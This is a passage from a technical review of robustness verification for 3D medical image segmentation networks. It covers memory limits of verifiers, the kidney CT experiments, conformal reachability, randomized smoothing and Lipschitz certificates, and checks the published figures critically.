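A 512×512 image has as many values as a 64×64×64 volume. A box that lets every pixel vary would need 275 GB of memory for one channel. Even a set that alters only 2,621 of the X-ray's pixels, about 1%, needs 2.7 GB per channel, or 176 GB in a layer with 64 full-size channels, so NNV's failure is unsurprising.

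α,β-CROWN does not store generators, but its backward pass needs an array of coefficients at each layer for every unit it bounds, and a segmentation network has a great many units. Handling fewer at a time saves memory and takes longer.

Hashemi and colleagues describe these runs only briefly and give no settings for either tool, so a specialist might have got further. They attribute the failures partly to the high perturbation levels. The failures are still good evidence that neither tool can handle such networks without special effort.

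Deterministic verifiers have succeeded on much smaller networks. The segmentation benchmark of Pal and colleagues uses images of 28×28 and 64×84 pixels. The U-Net benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* has two simplified networks for photographs of cars. One has four convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation and ReLU, and the other adds one average pooling and one transposed convolution. Their inputs have four channels of 31×47 pixels, about as many values as a volume of 18 voxels on a side. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, α,β-CROWN proved 39 of the problems in this benchmark. It was the only tool in the results table, and the benchmark did not count towards the scores.

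The competition's limits on time and memory make larger problems hard to include. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), limits each benchmark to six hours in total, on machines whose largest GPU has 24 GB of memory. The shortest beam-hardening proof in the TensorStar experiments took 15 hours. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, but its developers list convolution among the layers it supports without mentioning 3D convolution.

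*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the order in which NNV tried its methods in the previous round. NNV first ran the network on a fixed number of inputs from the set to look for a counterexample, then tried the approximation that needed the least computation. It used tighter and finally exact methods only if the property was still undecided. The same order makes sense for medical volumes, where a failed attempt can take days. NNV's star methods ran only on CPUs, and its developers added a sampling-based mode for larger networks.

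### What downsampling does to the claim

If the full problem is too large, the user can verify a smaller one, but the certificate then covers only the smaller problem. Stuart and Duggirala downsampled from 128 to 32 voxels per side, which divides the number of voxels by 64 and the memory for a box by 4,096.

The resulting proof can still apply to the original scan if the clinical system itself shrinks the scan before segmenting it. Suppose the system averages separate blocks of 4×4×4 voxels. If every original voxel can change independently by up to ε, so can every average. Random noise partly cancels out in the average, but in the worst case all 64 voxels change in the same direction. A proof that covers changes of up to ε in each voxel of the shrunken scan therefore also covers changes of up to ε in each voxel of the original. Interpolation methods that use negative weights can amplify a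 change, so the proof must then cover a larger radius for the shrunken scan.

Downsampling loses detail. A lesion of 64 original voxels has the volume of one coarse voxel, so the network may miss it even in the unaltered scan, and a certificate of stability would not reveal the miss. The proof also doesn't apply to a full-resolution network trained for the same organ, because that network has different weights and may respond to fine texture that the averaging removes.

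### Verifying one block at a time

Software often segments a large scan in blocks, moving a window across it. Verifying the network on one block keeps the clinical weights and the full resolution. For a whole scan, the time grows with the number of blocks, but the memory needed stays the same as for a single block.

Even a single block can be too large. The 3D U-Net of Çiçek and colleagues labels 44×44×28 voxels at a time, so covering a scan of 512×512×512 voxels takes 2,736 blocks. A box over the input for one block would need 16 TB per channel. Working in blocks therefore makes a whole-volume box feasible only for a network with much smaller blocks, though it helps considerably when the set has few variables.

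A proof for one block covers only the labels in that block. Verifying the region around a tumour might reassure a planner about the tumour's outline, but it does not rule out a false lesion elsewhere. Once the verifier has run on every block, the results can be combined soundly because each one holds for every scan in X. If windows overlap and the software averages their scores, a voxel's label is certain if every window containing the voxel certifies the same label.

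Proving each block separately loses some information. A brightness shift makes the whole scan darker or brighter, but separate proofs allow one block to be dark while its neighbour is bright. The individual verdicts remain correct, but a bound on the Dice score or the organ's volume may be looser than it would be if the blocks shared variables.

Preprocessing can also make the blocks depend on each other. If the software normalises the scan with the mean and standard deviation of all its voxels, a change in one block alters the input to every other block. The perturbation set for each block must then include this effect.

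### Using the receptive field

A voxel's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect its label. In a purely convolutional network it has a fixed size, so a local perturbation can change only nearby labels. With a receptive field of 88 voxels per side, an altered patch of 3×3×3 voxels can affect at most 90×90×90 labels. In a scan of 512×512×512 voxels, that is about half a percent of the labels.

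All labels outside the affected region are certain without any computation, so the verifier only has to follow the generators inside it. The final claim is the same as if the verifier had processed the whole scan. This method has the smallest downside of the ways to shrink the problem discussed here.

The saving depends on the scan being much larger than the receptive field. On Stuart and Duggirala's small volumes, a perturbation may reach most of the output. They found that beam hardening in one layer changed labels in several others. The method also fails for networks with instance normalisation or with transformer layers that share information across all positions, because any voxel can then affect any label. A perturbation of the whole scan reaches every label regardless of the network.

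### Simplifying or retraining the network

Some simplifications leave the network's function unchanged over X. A tool can merge fixed batch normalisation into a convolution, delete units that are never active and replace always-active ReLUs with the identity. A proof for the simplified network then also holds for the original, as long as the tool allows for rounding errors.

Removing pooling or reducing the number of channels produces a different network, so Stuart and Duggirala's results, for example, apply only to their simplified U-Net. Transferring a certificate to the original network would require a proof that the two networks' scores never differ by more than d on any input in X. A voxel whose simplified score always stays more than d away from the threshold would then keep its label in the original network too. But proving such a bound means analysing both networks together, which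 may be harder than verifying the original directly.

Developers can train a network so that verifying it takes less computation. For example, they can add a penalty to the training loss for every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input range crosses zero. A network with fewer unstable ReLUs needs fewer extra generators and constraints, and its approximate ranges are tighter. If a hospital uses that same network, the certificate applies to it directly.

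The gain depends on the set of perturbations used in training. A network trained to keep its ReLUs stable under brightness shifts may still have many unstable ones under independent noise. Penalizing instability can also make the network less sensitive to faint differences in intensity, which may be the only sign that distinguishes a small lesion from healthy tissue. Developers who train this way therefore need to compare the new network with the old one on unaltered scans, and to report results for small lesions separately from those for whole organs.

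## What has been verified on 3D networks so far

Few groups have published proofs about 3D networks. Only Stuart and Duggirala appear to have published detailed verification results for a 3D segmentation network, from their kidney experiments. Others have verified 3D classifiers, which give one label to a whole volume. Another project announced a proof about brain lesions in MRI but seems never to have published the figures.

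### The kidney experiments

Stuart and Duggirala trained their own network, because medical imaging groups usually train a new one for each dataset. They picked 30 cases at random from KiTS, a public collection of CT scans with the kidneys outlined, and shrank each scan to 32×32×32 voxels. They then trained a 3D U-Net without pooling for 1,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

Stuart and Duggirala do not report a Dice score against the ground truth. The only sign of accuracy is the final cross-entropy loss, which they give as below 0.001 in the text and below 0.01 in the abstract. If the kidney fills 0.5% of a volume, a network that gave every voxel a 0.5% chance of being kidney, whatever the scan, would reach a loss of about 0.03. The trained network did better than that, but a low training loss doesn't show how well it outlines kidneys in new patients. Stuart and Duggirala concede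 that failures would be unsurprising in a poorly chosen network, but answer that their architecture, training algorithm and loss function are standard in medical imaging and now part of several commercial products. They add that their main aim was to show that the algorithm can verify such networks, not to judge this one.

They ran the verifier on scans 35, 36 and 37, using the same 32-core machine. Each run used one type of perturbation: darkening of voxels brighter than a threshold T, beam hardening in one or more layers, or a patch with values from 100 to 102. Of the 38 runs, 31 finished, four reached the one-week time limit and three ran out of memory.

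The table shows a selection of results. The Dice column gives the guaranteed Dice score against the reference mask, calculated for this report from the paper's published fragility using the bound derived earlier.

| Scan | Perturbation | Initial generators | Final generators | Fragility | Guaranteed Dice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Darkening, T = 240, ε = 0.005 | 1 | 18 | 0.006 | over 0.99 | 44 min |
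| 35 | Darkening, T = 128, ε = 0.005 | 50 | 1,016 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 35 h 20 min |
| 35 | Darkening, T = 128, ε = 0.01 | not given | – | – | – | over a week |
| 35 | Beam hardening, 50–51 levels | 1 | 821 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 18 h 1 min |
| 35 | Patch, size 3 | 3 | 613 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 17 h 38 min |
| 36 | Darkening, T = 200, ε = 0.005 | 6 | 208 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1 h 17 min |
| 36 | Darkening, T = 200, ε = 0.015 | 6 | 518 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 14 h 47 min |
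| 36 | Beam hardening, 50–51 levels | 1 | 1,278 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 83 h 31 min |
| 36 | Patch, size 1 | 1 | 58 | 0.006 | over 0.99 | 46 min |
| 36 | Patch, size 3 | 3 | 1,118 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 159 h 7 min |
| 37 | Beam hardening, 50–51 levels | 1 | 837 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 15 h 12 min |
| 37 | Patch, size 3 | 3 | 787 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 41 h 40 min |
| All three | Patch, size 5 | 5 | – | – | – | over a week |
| All three | Beam hardening, 50–150 levels | not given | – | – | – | out of memory |

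The finished runs took about 428 hours in total, or nearly 18 days. The longest came within nine hours of the limit. A small change in the set could greatly change the run time. On scan 36, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.015 at T = 200 made the run more than 11 times longer but didn't change the verdicts.

No finished run left more than three of the 32,768 voxels undecided. The over-approximation was therefore tight on these sets, though the sets were also very thin. Each patch voxel could vary by two grey levels, the beam-hardening strength by one, and each darkened voxel by less than four.

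### What the kidney proofs establish

As the perturbation sets are described, none of the finished runs covers the reference scan. This follows from the earlier discussion of the sets for darkening and beam hardening, and from the certainly changed voxels in every finished run for patches. So despite the guaranteed Dice scores in the table, none of the 31 results shows that the network keeps its mask under small changes to the scan.

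The proof limits the damage by showing that no scan in the set changes any voxels other than those that certainly change and the few left undecided. Finding the voxels that certainly change didn't require a proof, because running the network once on any scan in the set would have exposed them all.

The size-3 patch on scan 36 shows how much this is worth. The reference mask has 151 kidney voxels. The verifier found 39 voxels that certainly change and left 3 undecided, so at most 42 can change, and the fragility is 42/151 = 0.28. In the worst case, all 42 are kidney voxels that disappear from the mask:

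Dice against R ≥ 2 × 109 / (109 + 151) = 0.84

The counts also give an upper bound on the score. At least 39 voxels change, and the score is highest if all of them are background voxels added to the mask, which gives 2 × 151 / (190 + 151) = 0.89. Every scan in the set therefore produces a mask that differs noticeably from the reference mask, but no scan makes the kidney disappear from the mask.

The figure of 151 is not obvious from the paper because the column for the number of kidney voxels in the reference mask is inconsistent. The number should be the same in every run on the same scan, but for scan 36 it varies from 125 to 152. In the size-3 patch run it is 126, which would make the fragility 0.33 instead of the published 0.28. Dividing by 151 reproduces the larger fragilities for this scan, and 151 is also the count in the runs where no label changed.

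The column probably counts the voxels certified as kidney in the altered scans. If so, and if no voxel is undecided, the count plus the number of changed voxels must always be odd or always be even for a given scan, because each changed label moves the number of kidney voxels up or down by one. All 21 finished runs without undecided voxels fit this pattern. If this reading is right, the Dice score for the size-3 patch on scan 36 is between 0.85 and 0.86 for every scan in the set.

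This does not resolve the inconsistencies in the other two scans. For scan 37, a fragility of 0.024 with two changed voxels implies more than 80 kidney voxels, but a fragility of 0.33 with 25 changed voxels implies fewer than 77. For scan 35, the size-1 patch has two changed voxels and a darkening run has one, but both have a fragility of 0.006. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern of results.

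The mismatch noted earlier between the stated patch size and its 3 initial generators is more serious, because it leaves unclear which alterations the certificate for scan 36 covers. Anyone wanting to rely on that certificate would have to inspect the code.

Some of the darkening runs are also redundant. For the same scan and threshold, the set for ε = 0.005 lies inside the set for ε = 0.015, so a proof for the larger set covers the smaller one. Counting only the largest finished set in each series leaves 17 separate results. In one series, on scan 37 with T = 200, the verifier left one voxel undecided at ε = 0.01 but none at ε = 0.005 or 0.015. A smaller set should be easier to decide, so this suggests a misprint or numerical trouble in the linear programs.

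According to the abstract, perturbing less than 3% of the input voxels can misclassify up to 20% of the output voxels. The 20% is relative to the size of the kidney, and the 42 voxels that may change on scan 36 are only 0.13% of the output. But the abstract also understates the effect, because the published fragilities reach 0.28 and 0.33, and the patch that produced the 0.28 altered at most 27 voxels, less than 0.1% of the input.

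### Proofs for classifiers of videos and volumes

A classifier is easier to verify than a segmentation network because the verifier has to check only one label. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a network that recognises handwritten digits in four-frame videos. They used ten videos and let every pixel in every frame change by up to 1, 2 or 3 grey levels. At each limit, VolumeStar proved the network robust on 7 of the 10 videos and left 3 undecided. Verification took an average of 36 to 38 seconds per video.

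Unlike the kidney sets, these sets contain the unaltered input, so the results are robustness certificates in the ordinary sense. However, they provide little evidence about scale. Ten videos are a small sample, and because the result was the same at all three limits, the test does not show where the method starts to fail. Tumlin and colleagues describe their evaluations as feasibility demonstrations and note that more or larger frames increase both memory and time.

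An earlier test of the same representation, then called VideoStar, shows more clearly where it weakens. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) quotes the results on 215 videos of traffic signs. The share of videos proved robust fell from 91% for perturbations of one grey level to 75% for two and 57% for three, while the average time rose from 222 to 1,044 seconds.

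The NNV3 paper contains no results for 3D medical scans. VeriVITAL's tutorial on medical imaging has example code for proving a property of a 3D medical classifier, but it includes no results and no worked example of 3D segmentation.

Varghese and colleagues report certified results on 3D biological images. Their method, spatio-temporal bound propagation (STBP), applies to perturbations shared by several slices or frames. Positive and negative kernel weights can then partly cancel, as they can under a brightness shift, so the first layer's outputs vary less than under independent changes. STBP computes this smaller range exactly.

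After the first layer, STBP keeps only the ranges and forgets which values were linked. In a test on digit videos, the exact first layer made the ranges about 1.2 times narrower than plain interval bounds, and the advantage stayed about that size in the later layers. There are three ways to continue from there:

- Interval bound propagation is sound and fast, but often loose.
- The Lipschitz variant calculates, for each later layer, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these factors limits how far the scores can move, so this variant is also sound.
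- The sampling variant runs the rest of the network on points around the possible outputs of the first layer and records the extremes. It can miss the worst case, and Varghese and colleagues state that it is not strictly sound.

The Lipschitz variant was evaluated on Synapse3D, a dataset of small volumes from the MedMNIST collection. The network classifies a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, as excitatory or inhibitory. It has three convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of volumes that the network classifies correctly and provably still would under every allowed perturbation. The CROWN-IBP method combines interval and linear bounds.

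| Volume | Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32×32 | Intervals | 0 | 19.8 | 72.9 |
| 32×32×32 | CROWN-IBP | 0 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| 32×32×32 | STBP-Lipschitz | 1.1 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 32×32×32 | STBP-Lipschitz, patch only | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 64×64×64 | Intervals | 0 | 0 | 73.0 |
| 64×64×64 | CROWN-IBP | 0 | 8.2 | 73.0 |
| 64×64×64 | STBP-Lipschitz | 0 | 0 | 73.0 |
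| 64×64×64 | STBP-Lipschitz, patch only | 0 | 33.3 | 73.0 |

All of these methods took less than a thirtieth of a second per volume, even at 64×64×64 voxels, whereas TensorStars need hours for a volume of 32×32×32. However, verifying a classifier with a single output is a much smaller problem than verifying a segmentation network. The faster methods also certify only small perturbations. At 64×64×64, none of them certified any volume at ε = 0.01. If intensities run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

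At a fixed ε, shared perturbations give the attacker less power than independent ones, because every shared perturbation is also one of the independent perturbations. Varghese and colleagues argue the opposite, and offer it as part of the reason the certifiable ε is small. The patch rows are also easier to certify than the others, because most of the volume stays fixed. When the whole 64×64×64 volume was perturbed at ε = 0.001, STBP-Lipschitz certified nothing and CROWN-IBP certified 8.2%.

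The meaning of the 73% is also uncertain because Varghese and colleagues do not report how many volumes belong to each class. If 73% belong to one class, a network that always predicts that class would score 73% and be robust to every perturbation. The two networks, trained at different resolutions, have almost identical accuracy without perturbation (72.9% and 73.0%), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Varghese and colleagues also write that robust accuracy is over 85% for their driving and medical datasets, but their tables show at most 84.2% for driving and 73.0% for Synapse3D.

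The most striking speed comparison is on traffic-sign videos, where the reported times at one grey level are 0.1 seconds for STBP and 222 seconds for VideoStar. However, the STBP time is for its sampling variant, which does not produce a proof. The two methods were also tested on different networks, with accuracies of 71% for STBP and 87.5% for VideoStar. One STBP result is given as 99.98% of 215 samples, but no whole number of samples gives that percentage.

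### The claim about lesions in MRI

In November 2024, a group at Vanderbilt University, the home of NNV, claimed to have verified a much harder medical task. Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) list the first formal verification of medical image segmentation among the key results in *FMitF*, a poster for a meeting of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. They say the work extends to 3D MRI and the segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions, with guarantees on worst-case performance. Johnson and colleagues repeat these claims on a slide for the same meeting.

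Neither document specifies the network, the size of the volumes, the perturbation set, the property or the number of certified scans, and no later paper appears to provide these details. The work may have applied a 2D network to the MRI volume slice by slice, or it may have used a small 3D network. Without these details, nobody outside the group can check the claim or compare it with the kidney results.

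Later work by the same group gives some reason for caution. The NNV3 paper, which Johnson and Oguz co-wrote and which acknowledges the same grant, refers to 2D lung X-rays for medical segmentation, and to probabilistic guarantees instead of sound proofs. NNV3's documentation also shows no support for passing a VolumeStar through 3D transposed convolution, which a standard 3D U-Net needs.

Both groups claim to have been first. Stuart and Duggirala describe their 2025 paper as the first to extend robustness verification to biomedical imaging data. That claim is too broad as worded, because *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* had already analysed classifiers on MRI data in 2021. The Vanderbilt claim predates the kidney paper and concerns segmentation, but the public evidence for it is a poster and a slide. Stuart and Duggirala have the better claim to the first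 published results for a 3D medical segmentation network.

### The distance to clinical resolution

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published sound certificate for a 3D segmentation network at clinical resolution. The kidney proofs are sound in principle, but they cover a simplified network on volumes of 32×32×32 voxels. If such a volume spans 400 mm in each direction, each voxel is 12.5 mm wide and represents almost 2 ml of tissue, compared with a width of about 0.8 mm at 512 voxels per side. A tumour 10 mm across would be smaller than one of the coarse voxels, so a proof about the coarse mask does not show how well a clinical network outlines that tumour.

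The classification results do not close this gap, because the largest volumes that Varghese and colleagues certified have 64 voxels per side, an eighth of the clinical figure, and each proof covers one label instead of one per voxel. Even at 32×32×32, no one has published a proof that a 3D segmentation network produces the same mask for a reference scan and every version of it within a realistic range of noise. Such a proof could be feasible at this size for a fault with one variable, such as a mild brightness shift, and it would be the first ordinary robustness certificate for a 3D medical mask.

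## Guarantees for networks too large for reachability

Sound verifiers have run out of memory even on 2D segmentation networks, so guarantees for full-size clinical networks have to come from other methods. Conformal reachability runs the network on thousands of altered scans and computes a region that contains nearly all of its outputs. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's prediction with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the scan. Lipschitz certificates apply to networks trained so that their scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the scan changes.

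### Conformal reachability

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues introduced this method for segmentation in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025). It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique for calculating, from a sample of errors, a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. The user chooses a perturbation set X and a probability distribution over it, such as the uniform distribution.

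In the simplest version, the tool first runs the network on some altered scans drawn from this distribution. For each output score k, it records the mean cₖ and the largest distance τₖ from that mean. It then draws a fresh sample of m altered scans, called the calibration set, and computes one number for each scan's output y:

R = the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ over all scores k

If R is 1.2, at least one score was 20% further from its mean than it ever was in the first sample, and no score exceeded its earlier maximum distance by more than 20%. The tool sets its limit, R*, to one of the highest values of R. The outputs with R ≤ R* form a box that extends τₖR* to either side of each mean.

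Using the largest ratio gives a statement about all the scores at once. A separate 99.9% guarantee for each of the 262,144 pixels of a chest X-ray would be much weaker, because it would allow about 262 pixels per image, on average, to leave their ranges.

A box ignores how scores vary together, so it can be much larger than necessary. The 2025 method therefore adds a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the network on X. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, which documents the version built into NNV3, describes four steps:

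1. Find the few directions in which the sampled outputs vary most, and describe each output by its position along them.
2. Train a small ReLU network to predict these positions from the weights of the perturbation.
3. Compute the small network's reachable set with star sets.
4. Measure the surrogate's errors on the calibration set, bound them with a box as above, and enlarge the star set by that box.

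The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, because the tool measures the errors on scans not used in training. A poor surrogate only makes the final set larger.

If thousands of voxels can change independently, the small network becomes impractical and the tool uses the plain box instead. In their second paper of 2025, Hashemi and colleagues avoid this with a "clipping block". This surrogate runs the original network and moves its output to the nearest point in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the training outputs. The hull is already known, so the tool needs no reachability computation, whatever the perturbation. Calibration then bounds how far outputs have to move to reach the hull.

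### How many samples the guarantee needs

The resulting guarantee involves two probabilities, confidence and coverage. For example, with 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, a new altered scan from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance (the coverage) of giving an output inside the computed set.

Suppose the tool uses the largest of the m calibration values as its limit. The coverage can be below 99.9% only if all m values fall in the lower 99.9% of the distribution of R. The probability of that is at most 0.999ᵐ, so 99.9% confidence requires

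0.999ᵐ ≤ 0.001, or m ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 = 6,904.3

The calibration set therefore needs 6,905 scans. If the tool uses the second-largest value, a single extreme scan cannot determine the size of the set, but the limit is also too low when exactly one value falls in the top 0.1%. The condition becomes

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹ ≤ 0.001

The smallest m that satisfies it is 9,230, the number that Tumlin and colleagues report for NNV3.

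Conformal inference also has a simpler, one-level guarantee, which needs only 999 scans for 99.9% coverage. But that coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the tool might have drawn. With 999 scans and the largest value as the limit, there is a 37% chance that the set the tool computes has coverage below 99.9%.

If only one property matters, a tester can calibrate it directly. For example, the tester could draw 6,905 altered scans, compute the Dice score of each resulting mask against the reference mask, and use the lowest score as the lower limit. The two-level guarantee then applies to the Dice score, without a surrogate or a box in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The computed set is more useful for getting verdicts on individual voxels or checking several properties later.

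### Results on lung X-rays and retinal scans

Hashemi and colleagues applied the clipping version to the U-Nets for chest X-rays and retinal scans (OCTA-500) on which α,β-CROWN and NNV had run out of memory. They used 4,000 altered images to build the hull and 8,000 to calibrate, and took the second-largest value as the limit. This gives 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. Each image took an average of 5.6 minutes for the X-rays and 9.8 minutes for the retinal scans.

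They tested 200 images from each dataset under two kinds of perturbation. One altered the whole image slightly, and the other darkened a random selection of bright pixels, which made up 1% or 6% of the image in the illustrated examples. The paper plots the average robustness values but does not give the numbers. It describes the darkening as running from partial to complete blackness, so the set appears to exclude the unaltered image, like the darkening set in the kidney experiments.

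Hashemi and colleagues measured how conservative the bounds were on only one image, a street scene, because the check needed a million runs of the network. The observed range of each score was on average about 53% as wide as the computed range. Only about three outputs in a million fell outside the computed ranges, although the guarantee allowed one in a thousand. Part of this margin arises because the verdicts use a separate range for each score, and together these ranges form a box larger than the calibrated set. It is unknown whether the bounds for lung and retina images are equally loose.

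### What a sampled guarantee leaves out

An adversarial scan can lie in the 0.1% the guarantee leaves out. Random sampling is very unlikely to find one when many voxels vary independently. For the U-Net in the attack experiments described earlier, a conformal guarantee based on random noise could be correct without revealing the attack.

A comparison by Hashemi and colleagues on street scenes has the same limitation. They drew perturbations uniformly from a ball around each image, which contains all changes up to a certain length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). At the largest radius, 0.82, the plain conformal box left 0.08% of pixels undecided, while a smoothing method left 39%. However, the images have 6.3 million intensity values, and if these run from 0 to 1, a random change of length 0.82 alters a typical value by less than a tenth of a grey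 level. The smoothing certificate also covers the worst change of that length, which is a much stronger claim. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ.

The cases a guarantee leaves out matter less for faults with few unknowns. If a brightness shift is drawn uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05, the shifts that a 99.9% guarantee does not cover have a total length of at most 0.0001. A network could still fail at those shifts, but it would have to work correctly at shifts almost identical to them.

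How well the guarantee holds in use also depends on the choice of distribution. If real faults are never more than ten times as likely in any part of X as the tester assumed, at most 1% of them can fall outside the set, instead of 0.1%. If the tester assigned zero probability to a fault that occurs, the guarantee does not cover it. The probability refers to altered versions of one scan, not to future patients, and each new scan needs its own calibration. A hospital that issued 1,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence should expect at most one, on average, to have less coverage than stated.

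NNV3 reports "UNSAT" for both sound and probabilistic results. In both modes it means that the computed set does not intersect the unsafe region, but in the probabilistic mode the set may omit some real outputs. Tumlin and colleagues obtained this verdict for three properties of an object detector in about two minutes each. To interpret it correctly, readers need to know which mode was used.

### Randomized smoothing

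Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the scan, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on every copy. Each voxel gets the label that the network assigns it most often, and these labels form the mask of the "smoothed" network. Small changes to the scan cannot affect this mask much, because the noisy copies of two similar scans have heavily overlapping distributions.

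Suppose the network gives a voxel the label "kidney" in at least a share τ of all possible noisy copies, where τ is above one half. If the scan then changes by a length r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r. The share of "kidney" votes falls furthest if the network's answer switches at a flat boundary that lies across the direction of the change. Even then, the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ)

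where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(τ). For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the label is certain for every change shorter than 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169.

The true share of votes is unknown, so the method estimates it from a limited number of copies and runs a statistical test for each voxel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced SegCertify, which adapts this method to segmentation. Some voxels, especially near boundaries, never get a clear enough vote and would make a certificate for the whole mask fail, so SegCertify abstains on them and certifies the rest. The abstentions correspond to undecided voxels, so the Dice bounds derived earlier also apply to the smoothed mask.

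The other problem is that errors add up over many tests. With a million pixels and a 0.1% error rate for each, up to 1,000 pixels could be certified wrongly. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest fix, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. The less strict Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the requirement a little at each step.

The Bonferroni correction requires few extra runs. If a class's true share of the votes for a voxel is τ or less, the chance that all n votes go to that class is at most τⁿ. To keep the overall error at 0.1% over N voxels, the correction requires τⁿ ≤ 0.001/N. With τ = 0.75, a volume of 32×32×32 voxels needs 61 noisy copies and one of 512×512×512 needs 90. Voxels with a few dissenting votes need more copies, or the method abstains on them.

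*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo et al., 2023) brought smoothing to medical images. Massena and colleagues cite it as an example of smoothing with diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise and can clean each noisy copy before the network segments it. Later methods aim to certify more of the mask. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al.) relies on a label depending mostly on nearby pixels. Its method used 153,600 noisy copies and took 20 minutes per street scene. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation Using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) certifies a broader class where the exact one is in doubt. In the comparison by Hashemi and colleagues, this reduced abstentions from 7% to 5% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and from 39% to 28%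 at 0.82.

The certificate covers the smoothed network, not the original one. A hospital that certifies the vote but runs the original network once per scan has no guarantee for the mask it uses. As VeriVITAL points out, the two networks are identical only if σ = 0, and the certified radius is then 0 too. The smoothed network may also be less accurate, because noise of σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, enough to hide a faint lesion.

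Clinicians need the radius converted to grey levels before they can judge it. A radius of 0.169 covers a change of 43 grey levels in one voxel if the others stay the same. If every voxel of a 32×32×32 volume shifts equally, the L2 length of the change is 181 times the shift in each voxel, so the same radius covers a shift of only a quarter of a grey level. For a 128×128×128 volume, it covers 0.03 grey levels. L2 certificates are therefore better suited to faults in a few voxels than to brightness shifts or beam hardening.

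### Lipschitz certificates

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by ε in the L2 norm never changes the output, the list of all scores for all voxels, by more than Lε in the same norm. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues therefore train networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. They also divide the joined channels at a skip connection by the square root of the number of branches, and replace batch normalisation with a step that only centres the values. They left out transformers because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

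Suppose a voxel's highest score exceeds its second-highest by a margin M. The shortest change that makes them equal lowers one by M/2 and raises the other by M/2, which has length M/√2. The label therefore cannot change unless the scan changes by at least

r = M / (√2 L)

All voxels share the same limited change in the output. To alter a group of labels, an attacker must change the scores of each voxel in the group, and the squares of these changes add up. A perturbation of length ε can therefore alter the labels of a group only if

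r₁² + r₂² + … + rₖ² ≤ ε²

where r₁ to rₖ are the values of r for the voxels in the group. To find the largest possible group, the tool sorts the voxels by r and adds up squares, smallest first, until the sum would exceed ε².

Suppose an organ has 1,000 voxels, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, and that 400 voxels near its surface have a margin of 0.02 while all others have margins above 0.15. Each of the 400 has r² = 0.0002, so any one of them could change by itself, and a voxel-by-voxel method would leave all 400 undecided. That method would bound the fragility at 0.4 and guarantee a Dice score of 0.75 against the reference mask. But the total budget is ε² = 0.01, so at most 50 of the 400 can change together. This lowers the fragility bound to 0.05 and raises the guaranteed Dice score to 0.974.

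If the tool counts only the lesion's voxels, the same sorting bounds the share of the lesion that the network can miss. For intersection over union, the attacker can remove correct pixels or add false ones, so the tool tries every way to split the budget between the two. This took 8 milliseconds per image in the December 2025 paper.

Massena and colleagues compared their certificates with SegCertify on 1024×1024-pixel street scenes. The table gives the share of pixels guaranteed to have the correct label, counting abstentions as errors.

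| ε | Method | Runs of the network | Guaranteed correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

The Lipschitz certificates are about 600 times faster to compute than SegCertify's, but SegCertify guarantees more pixels when it has enough noisy copies of the image. This comparison used a different network for each method, because SegCertify does not need the Lipschitz constraints. When both methods ran on the same constrained network, using small photographs of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to guarantee more pixels.

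The constraints reduce accuracy. A constrained network trained for accuracy reached a mean intersection over union of 51.8, compared with 64.6 for the same architecture without constraints. The constrained network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the networks in the table have larger margins but even lower accuracy.

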